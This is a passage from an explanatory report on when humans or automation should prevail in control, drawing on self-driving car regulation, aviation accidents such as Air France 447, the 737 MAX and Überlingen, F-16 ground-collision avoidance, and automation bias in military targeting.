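A maker can allow longer than the 10-second minimum. The car may begin to stop at once only if it or the system fails severely.

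A car at motorway speed travels a long way in ten seconds. The figures in this table are for a car that holds its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Distance to stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

When a handover is planned, such as at a motorway exit, the car must alert the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the alert must come at least half a kilometre ahead. When the handover is unplanned, such as at a patch of missing lane markings, the car must alert the driver as soon as it detects the problem.

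Some hazards leave no time to ask the driver to take over. If a load falls off a lorry 100 metres ahead, the car has to respond by itself, braking at full force if necessary. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. Adaptive cruise control doesn't have to do either, because the driver does the hard braking. The makers of Level 3 cars had to automate hard braking before they could let the driver look away from the road.

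The regulation also tries to ensure that the driver is ready to take over. The car must check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, so the driver can watch a film but cannot sleep. If the driver responds to the request only by taking the wheel, the car must confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of the eyes, before it gives up control. It may not then switch to lane centring or another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This rules out one kind of mode confusion, in which a driver thinks the car is still doing part of the driving. None of these checks shows whether the driver has understood why the car issued the request.

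### Why the first Level 3 cars stayed in traffic jams

The original version of the regulation capped the speed at 60 km/h. The current version allows 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during the minimum risk manoeuvre. The likely reason is that a car that stops in its lane because nobody took over is a nuisance in a traffic jam but could cause a fatal crash in the fast lane of a free-flowing motorway.

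The regulation also confines these cars to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Makers added their own limits. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 worked only up to 60 km/h and not in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or below 3 °C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). In the United States, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked only on certain stretches of motorway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

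Slow human takeovers explain part of this. If a driver could take over instantly, a car could drive itself until the first drops of rain. If the driver needs 10 seconds, the car has to drive through the start of the shower, so it must either cope with some rain or not drive itself when rain is likely. Other limits had nothing to do with takeovers. Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany eventually rose to 95 km/h, and auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* reports that its computers were not powerful enough for higher speeds.

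Few people bought the resulting systems. In December 2021, Mercedes became the first carmaker to meet the international requirements, and it began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022. Early in 2026 it left the system out of its updated S-Class, blaming lukewarm demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. BMW dropped its system from the updated 7 Series that spring because it could not make a profit on it. Stellantis shelved a Level 3 system before putting it on sale, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of earlier reports.

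Both German companies are now promoting Level 2 systems that work in more places. BMW's costs €1,450, compared with €5,110 for its Level 3 option. Part of the difference pays for extra sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The shift in responsibility also adds to the price. *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*, in auto motor und sport, explains that a maker responsible for the driving has far more testing and documentation to do. Buyers seem to prefer a car that helps on most journeys, even if they have to watch it, over one that drives unsupervised only in traffic jams.

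Level 3 may return. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW is still developing the technology. In November 2026 Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, admitted that the company had been too early. Motor1 took this to mean that Mercedes would skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4 after 2030 (*Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*). Auto.cz disagrees, citing other company statements about a version that would work at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather, though they give no date for it.

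### When an attentive driver has too little time

A Level 2 car doesn't have to give its driver 10 seconds to take over, because the driver should already be watching. Two US investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concern whether a driver who is watching can always take over in time.

The first concerns poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when their view is poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to recognise conditions such as glare or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla has since developed an update, but its own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage in March 2026 and has widened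 it beyond the original 2.4 million cars.

A driver can see glare or fog without an alert, but not how much of the road the cameras are missing. In several of the crashes, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver who can still see that vehicle has no obvious reason to think FSD has missed it, and may wait too long for the car to brake.

The second investigation is about sudden manoeuvres. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involve cars that drove through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Some cars stopped at a red light, then set off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. The agency wants to know whether drivers had any warning or enough time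 to respond. These reports date from the start of the inquiry and many are drivers' complaints, so they do not show how often FSD makes such mistakes.

Supervising a car can be harder than driving it. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the average takeover time at Level 2 was 2.14 seconds. A car that pulls away from a red light by mistake at 2 m/s² travels 4.6 metres in that time, about its own length, before the driver starts to brake. The driver of an ordinary car never has to guard against this, because the car doesn't set off unless the driver presses the pedal. An FSD driver could keep a foot over the brake at every light, but preparing to overrule the car at every junction is much of the work of driving it.

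### Air France 447

In the best-known failed handover in aviation, the crew took over quickly. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot switched itself off, followed by the automatic thrust control.

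The account that follows comes from the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, published in 2012. The times are approximate.

| Time after the autopilot disconnects | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 second | One co-pilot says that he has the controls. He begins to raise the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
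| 1 minute 5 seconds | The aircraft reaches its highest point, nearly 38,000 feet |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The aircraft was flying normally when the autopilot disconnected. If the crew had kept the nose and thrust roughly where they were, it would have flown on safely, and the probes cleared within about a minute. Instead, the flying pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot mostly kept it raised, and the aircraft fell at about 10,000 feet per minute.

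When the crew took control, the aircraft no longer behaved the way they were used to. An A330 normally prevents its pilots from stalling it, whatever they do with the controls, but the system that does this needs reliable airspeed readings and had also stopped working. A message on the display indicated the change. The other co-pilot told the flying pilot to descend, who briefly eased the climb, but neither of them ever mentioned a stall.

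The stall warning may have made things worse, because it responded to the pilot's actions the wrong way round. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. The computers treated readings taken at very low speeds as invalid, so the alarm cut out once the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

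The BEA found that the crew flew the aircraft into a stall with inappropriate control inputs and did not recognise it. It also found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed, and that surprise played a large part in the first few seconds. This is an extreme case of Bainbridge's irony, because the automation had flown nearly all of their cruising hours and then handed control back in conditions they had never practised.

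Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and kept control, so the handover could succeed. But a design that relies on the crew has to work with every crew, including a tired one at two in the morning. An airliner can't pull over like a Level 3 car, although some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses. The automation could still have held the nose and thrust steady for a minute, which needs no airspeed reading, while the pilots worked out what had gone wrong.

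### Who takes the blame

After a late or clumsy takeover, the last person to touch the controls is easy to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of the same name. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, despite having had only limited control. Air France 447 is one of her main examples.

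The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits Elish's description. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she had time to stop the car and was looking at her phone. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning to check how much control the person really had. Someone who ignores the road for long stretches deserves more blame than a driver whose car suddenly sets off through a red light.

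Crash statistics can shift blame in the same way. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous 5 seconds, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) from Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal to NHTSA. The agency's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD gets into trouble and the driver takes over 8 seconds before the crash, the crash counts under NHTSA's rule but not Tesla's. A longer window also includes some crashes that the automation had nothing to do with. Any short window would still miss some failed handovers, such as Air France 447, whose pilots had been in control for more than four minutes when the plane hit the sea.

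In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami explicitly divided the blame in Benavides v. Tesla, a case about an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

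The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had led them to trust it too much. Tesla replied that McGee alone was at fault. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control, and Tesla said that no car made in 2019 or today would have prevented the crash. The jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

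The driver had told the court that he accepted some of the blame, and the jury did not excuse him. But it rejected the idea that his mistake cleared Tesla, which had designed the system to rely on his attention. Tesla called the verdict wrong, asked the trial judge to overturn it or order a new trial, and said it would appeal.

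## Who prevails when human and machine disagree

Any system that a person and a machine can both control needs a rule for which one prevails when they disagree. In the Key Largo crash, George McGee's foot on the accelerator overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla had designed the car that way, assuming that a driver who presses a pedal has a reason to.

### Four rules

| Rule | Example | What it assumes | How it can fail |
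|---|---|---|---|
| The human always wins | Touching the brake cancels cruise control | The person has noticed something the machine missed | The person is confused or unconscious |
| The machine always wins | Anti-lock brakes release a locking wheel however hard the driver presses | The machine does this one job better than any person | A sensor is wrong, or the designer did not foresee the situation |
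| The machine wins within a limit | Lane-keeping assistance turns the wheel, but gently enough for the driver to overpower it | Either may be wrong, so the machine's mistakes must be small enough to correct | The limit is too loose to protect anyone, or too tight to help |
| Whoever can still act wins | An aircraft lands itself if its pilot collapses | A person who can act is likelier to be right, but one who can't needs help | The machine misjudges whether the person can act |

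It isn't enough to ask who makes fewer mistakes overall. The rule matters only when the two disagree, and one kind of mistake may be much worse than the other. Suppose the machine is right in a fraction p of disagreements. Let H be the harm done when the person prevails and is wrong, and M the harm done when the machine prevails and is wrong. Letting the machine prevail does less harm on average if

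p > M / (M + H)

H is the harm done if the human prevails and is wrong, and M is the harm done if the machine prevails and is wrong. If H is 99 times M, the machine should prevail even if it is right only 2 times in 100, but if M is 99 times H, it should give way unless it is right more than 99 times in 100. An authority limit reduces M, because a machine that can push only gently or briefly does less damage when it is wrong.

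Automatic emergency braking can override the driver, which de Winter and colleagues describe as a form of traded control for moments when time is short. A needless stop is unpleasant and occasionally dangerous, but usually much less harmful than a collision at full speed.

### Hard and soft limits in airliners

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly without stalling, breaking or going out of control. On many modern airliners, computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and the maker can program them to keep the aircraft inside the envelope. Engineers call this flight envelope protection.

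Kahn and colleagues contrast Airbus's hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed, with Boeing's soft limits, which the pilot can. If an Airbus pilot holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft normally banks to 67 degrees and no further. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel starts to push back at a bank of about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling. The difference seldom matters on an ordinary flight, because airliners rarely bank beyond 30 degrees.

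The case for hard limits is that they let a frightened pilot use the aircraft's full performance. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will raise the nose as far as they can without stalling the aircraft. A pilot with soft limits has to find that point by feel, and may stop short of it or go past it. After an Airbus A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009, its captain could pull the stick fully back just before landing on the Hudson River without risking a stall.

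The case for soft limits is that no designer can foresee every emergency. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled out of control over the Pacific and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out of the dive at around 5 g, twice the aircraft's design limit. The pull-out damaged the tail, but they landed safely. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have made the pull-out slower and used more height. But an aircraft with a hard bank limit might not have rolled into the dive.

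Hard limits also depend on the sensors. On Air France 447, the protection disappeared when the airspeed readings failed. On a Qantas Airbus A330 off Western Australia in 2008, one of the three air data units sent false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall, and twice pitched the nose down in level flight. Nobody died, but more than 100 people were injured, many thrown against the ceiling.

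Neither approach has proved clearly better. Kahn and colleagues note that both makers' aircraft have good safety records, and argue that either approach can work if the maker applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. They doubt that Boeing did so with the 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had. In some conditions, the engine housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

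The original MCAS acted on the reading of a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. The pilots could stop or reverse its movements with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go of the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Boeing had capped each movement but not the total. If each movement tilts the stabiliser 2.5 degrees nose-down and the pilot reverses only 2, six movements leave it 3 degrees further nose-down than it began.

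On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what followed. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, the automated system MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected it, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly reversed. All 189 people on board died.

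A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After the stabiliser had moved several times, the captain found the two switches that disconnect its motor. He turned the motor off and then on again, and when the problem returned, he turned it off for good. The crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right. After MCAS, the automatic trim system, pushed the nose down a second time, the crew used two switches to cut power to the trim motor. By then the aircraft was out of balance, and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the motor appears to have been back on, and the pilots used it briefly to raise the nose. Five seconds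 later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two 737 MAX crashes to 346.

In principle, a human could always overrule MCAS, and one of the three crews did so successfully. But the two switches only helped pilots who worked out that the stabiliser was the problem, and the same bad sensor was causing several other alarms. Lion Air's pilots could not look MCAS up because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the motor from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled that feature for MCAS because a pilot might well be pulling back when MCAS was supposed to activate.

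Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement, take "immediate action" to correct it, and follow the memorised procedure if it continued. FAA guidance supported these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing also tested the failure on pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, without the shaking column or the disagreeing instruments. On this basis, it classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

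The classification determined how much protection the design needed. If pilots can be counted on to correct a fault at once, a single sensor looks acceptable. Makers commonly allowed pilots about four seconds to respond. Congressional investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing also rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

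The FAA could have caught this, but an international panel concluded that the regulator had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so could not assess it independently, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA (2020) review lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabiliser as separate safety issues, and the redesign dealt with each.

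| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Acted on one | Compares both, and switches off if they disagree |
| Repetition | Could act again after five seconds | Acts once for each high reading |
| Total authority | No effective cap | The pilot always keeps enough control to raise the nose |
| Warning that the sensors disagree | Did not work on most aircraft | Required on all of them |

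An FAA official told Congress that a difference of 5.5 degrees between the two sensors' readings would disable MCAS, according to Shepardson (2019). On both accident flights, the difference was several times that. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* notes that the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so switching it off is safe. The new version prevails over the pilots only briefly, and only when the two sensors agree.

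### Überlingen

In the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots could not override faulty automated commands in time. Two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002 after one crew did the opposite of correct automated advice.

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon one might collide with the airliner. If a collision could be imminent, the two aircraft's systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres, and each instructs its crew to climb or descend. On most aircraft, the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

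Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen. The Tupolev carried 69 people, most of them schoolchildren on their way to Barcelona, and the Boeing carried two pilots. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. The system that would have shown him a collision warning was out of service for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment but could not reach him by phone.

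The times below come from the report of the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of this, repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The 757's crew reports that it is descending on TCAS's advice |
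| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had some grounds for obeying the controller, since the Tupolev's operations manual described his instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The 757's crew followed TCAS, as their training required.

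Either rule would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. Under TCAS's instructions, the Tupolev would have climbed while the 757 descended, and under the controller's, the Tupolev would have descended while the 757 stayed level. The aircraft collided because the 757's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both descended. The BFU blamed the controller for noticing the conflict too late and the Tupolev's crew for descending against TCAS's advice, but it also criticised the international rules as incomplete and partly contradictory.

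There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a controller told one to descend and its collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb. The captain of that jet followed the controller, and about 100 people were hurt when he dived to avoid the other aircraft.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, ruled that pilots must follow a TCAS order immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the order. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must stop telling that aircraft to turn, climb or descend until the risk of collision has passed.

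Engineers also changed the software to better handle a crew that disobeys. If one aircraft moves the wrong way, the newer version reverses its order to the other aircraft sooner. European rules required the newer version on all airliners by December 2015.

Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it has better information in the last half-minute before a possible collision. TCAS updates about once a second, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old, and TCAS has already coordinated the two aircraft's manoeuvres. The controller knows more about everything else, including other traffic and where each flight is going, so the rule puts TCAS first only for that short time.

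### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force went further with the F-16 fighter and let the machine perform the escape maneuver itself. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that a 2003 review by Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure. An earlier study had missed the pattern because it did not compare the accidents with hours flown.

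The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works like this:

1. It predicts the aircraft's path from its position, altitude and motion, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain.
2. It works out whether an escape manoeuvre would still clear the ground.
3. It waits until there is almost no room left for the escape, and prompts the pilot to act.
4. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
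5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

The wait in step 3 makes the system acceptable to pilots who fly low on purpose. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second. It loses about 300 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, and about 210 metres more if rolling level and building up to 5 g takes another 1.5 seconds. The system could wait until the aircraft was a little over 510 metres up, less than four seconds from the ground. A pilot who means to pull out normally will already have started by then and will never notice the system.

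The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked three requirements. First, it must do no harm, for example by putting the aircraft out of control. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, attacks on ground targets or close formations. Third, it must prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots would probably switch off a system that often disrupted their flying, leaving them without its protection.

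In one rescue, a student passed out during a turn of more than 8 g, and his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor repeatedly radioed "Two recover". The F-16 rolled upright and pulled up by itself, and according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder. The instructor did not know whether to credit the student or the system until he watched the cockpit recording.

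Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and helped develop its automatic ground collision avoidance system, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is an earlier count. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. That figure is an estimate of what the system could do, while the saves are real events, although some of those pilots might have recovered without it.

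Needless activations are harder to assess. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, but those tests were designed to trigger it. The published counts cover saves, not how often the system has pulled up in service when the pilot was about to do so anyway. A conscious pilot can still override it.

Both Auto GCAS and the original MCAS moved the controls without a command from the pilot, but their mistakes have very different consequences. A false pull-up by Auto GCAS lasts a few seconds and takes the aircraft away from the ground. It could ruin an attack or endanger another jet in close formation, but it will rarely kill anyone. A false MCAS activation pushed the nose down soon after take-off, and MCAS then repeated it. In the formula above, M is small for Auto GCAS and was enormous for MCAS. Auto GCAS also takes little control from the pilot,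 since almost the only choice it removes when it acts is to hit the ground.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) still needs working equipment. Taiwan ordered it for its F-16s after earlier fatal crashes, but had not installed it when one of the jets fell into the sea on 6 January 2026. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) quotes a former F-16 instructor, Huang Yang-te, who warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence, because it relies on the jet's mission computer and could not have worked if that computer had failed. A month before the crash, another Taiwanese pilot passed out and dropped from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's radio calls woke him.

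### When the machine lands the aircraft

Emergency autoland takes control for much longer. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, introduced its version in 2019 for small aircraft that often have only one pilot. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its plans by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

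Garmin Emergency Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the system took over as designed and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

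Both pilots were conscious throughout. The system had taken control without their approval, and they could have switched it off, but they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressurization had failed. They decided to leave it on and supervised it for at least 19 minutes, ready to take over.

Autoland can safely have such wide authority because it is meant for pilots who can't fly, and because a pilot who can fly may take back control. In Colorado, it could not detect whether the pilots could fly. It broadcast "pilot incapacitation", and the tower treated the aircraft as having no working radio and closed the airport to other traffic. The operator said the crew left the system on partly because it was "all-or-nothing". If they could have taken back the radio while Autoland kept flying, they could have told the controllers what was wrong.

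One success is weak evidence of reliability, but more will probably follow. Over 1,700 aircraft had the system soon after the Colorado landing, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. American and European regulators have since approved it for another model, the Pilatus PC-12 Pro (Daleo, 2026, *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro*).

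## Approving targets that a computer proposes

In the Kabul strike, people picked out the car, followed it for eight hours and decided to fire. Armed forces increasingly use software to search intelligence and propose targets, which a person then accepts or rejects. That person is still in the loop, but plays little part in finding the target and often has little independent evidence about it.

### From searching to accepting or rejecting

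Target-finding software takes in records such as satellite images, intercepted calls and phone locations. It typically scores each person, vehicle or building by how closely it resembles known targets, and lists those above a threshold. An officer then sees an entry that may include a name, a location and a score.

When software proposes a target, a person's job changes from finding reasons to suspect somebody to finding reasons to reject the proposal. The evidence on the reviewer's screen is usually the same evidence the software used. If the software has linked a phone to the wrong man, his file will look consistent because it treats the phone as his. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs a source the software did not use, such as fresh video of the house or an analyst who knows the family.

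The confidence score can also mislead. In a scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, an officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike on a target with a score of 0.94. That score means a 94 percent chance of being right only if about 94 in 100 proposals with that score proved correct in tests under similar conditions. Otherwise, it shows little more than that this target ranks above one with a score of 0.90.

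Someone also has to set the threshold for proposing a target, and this choice may matter more than any single approval. Suppose the software proposes 100 people at a high threshold, 5 of them wrongly, and 1,000 at a lower one, 150 of them wrongly. Officers still review every name, but whoever lowered the threshold has given them 145 more mistakes to catch.

Reviewers are prone to two forms of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues call it an error of commission when a reviewer follows the machine's advice over contrary evidence, for example by approving the wrong man despite a doubtful photograph. They call it an error of omission when a reviewer misses something the machine did not flag, for example by assuming that a building is not a school because no warning appeared.

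### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and uses software to classify them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures.

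A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found that Patriot did its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas and probably stopping every one. But the system ran largely automatically, and its operators were "trained to trust the system's software". That suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for, but in Iraq Patriot faced only nine missiles amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

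With so few real missiles, a large share of the alarms from even very accurate software will be false. If it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights. If it also detected all nine real missiles, nearly a third of its 13 alarms would be false. An operator who knew only that the software was right 99.99 percent of the time would trust each alarm far too much. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the war, which matches two shootdowns out of eleven.

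The operators also had little information to check an alarm against. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems shared less information than commanders often assumed, and the board described a Patriot battery as potentially "very much alone" on the battlefield. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skill needed to track everything else in the sky. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss 20 years earlier.

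The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army laboratory's investigators had also asked for more expert crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. An approval button would have helped the crew little on its own, because their identification system was unreliable and their link to headquarters was weak.

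People can also make mistakes by rejecting a machine's correct assessment. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. The Navy had taught its crews to put human judgement first, which left human mistakes uncorrected, while the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the system, which left the system's mistakes uncorrected.

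### How readily people take the machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, and described its source as well tested or still in testing.

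People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while people who know a little overestimate both the technology and their own understanding of it.

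However, changing an answer is sometimes reasonable. In the untimed practice rounds, people averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. Participants who did better in practice rightly changed their answers less often.

Three years later, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to answer the question, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such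 as skill at the task.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds. Judging from the number of rounds analysed, this figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it, so it may overstate how much they distrusted AI.

The cadets' result is encouraging. Military training may explain it, but the study can't show that. The cadets were volunteers taking a short survey, with no lives at stake. More importantly, they examined the picture and gave an answer before they received the advice. An officer reviewing a proposed target sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate opinion. If forming their own answer first protects people, reviewers should assess the evidence before they see the score, which takes more time.

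### Lavender and the 20-second review

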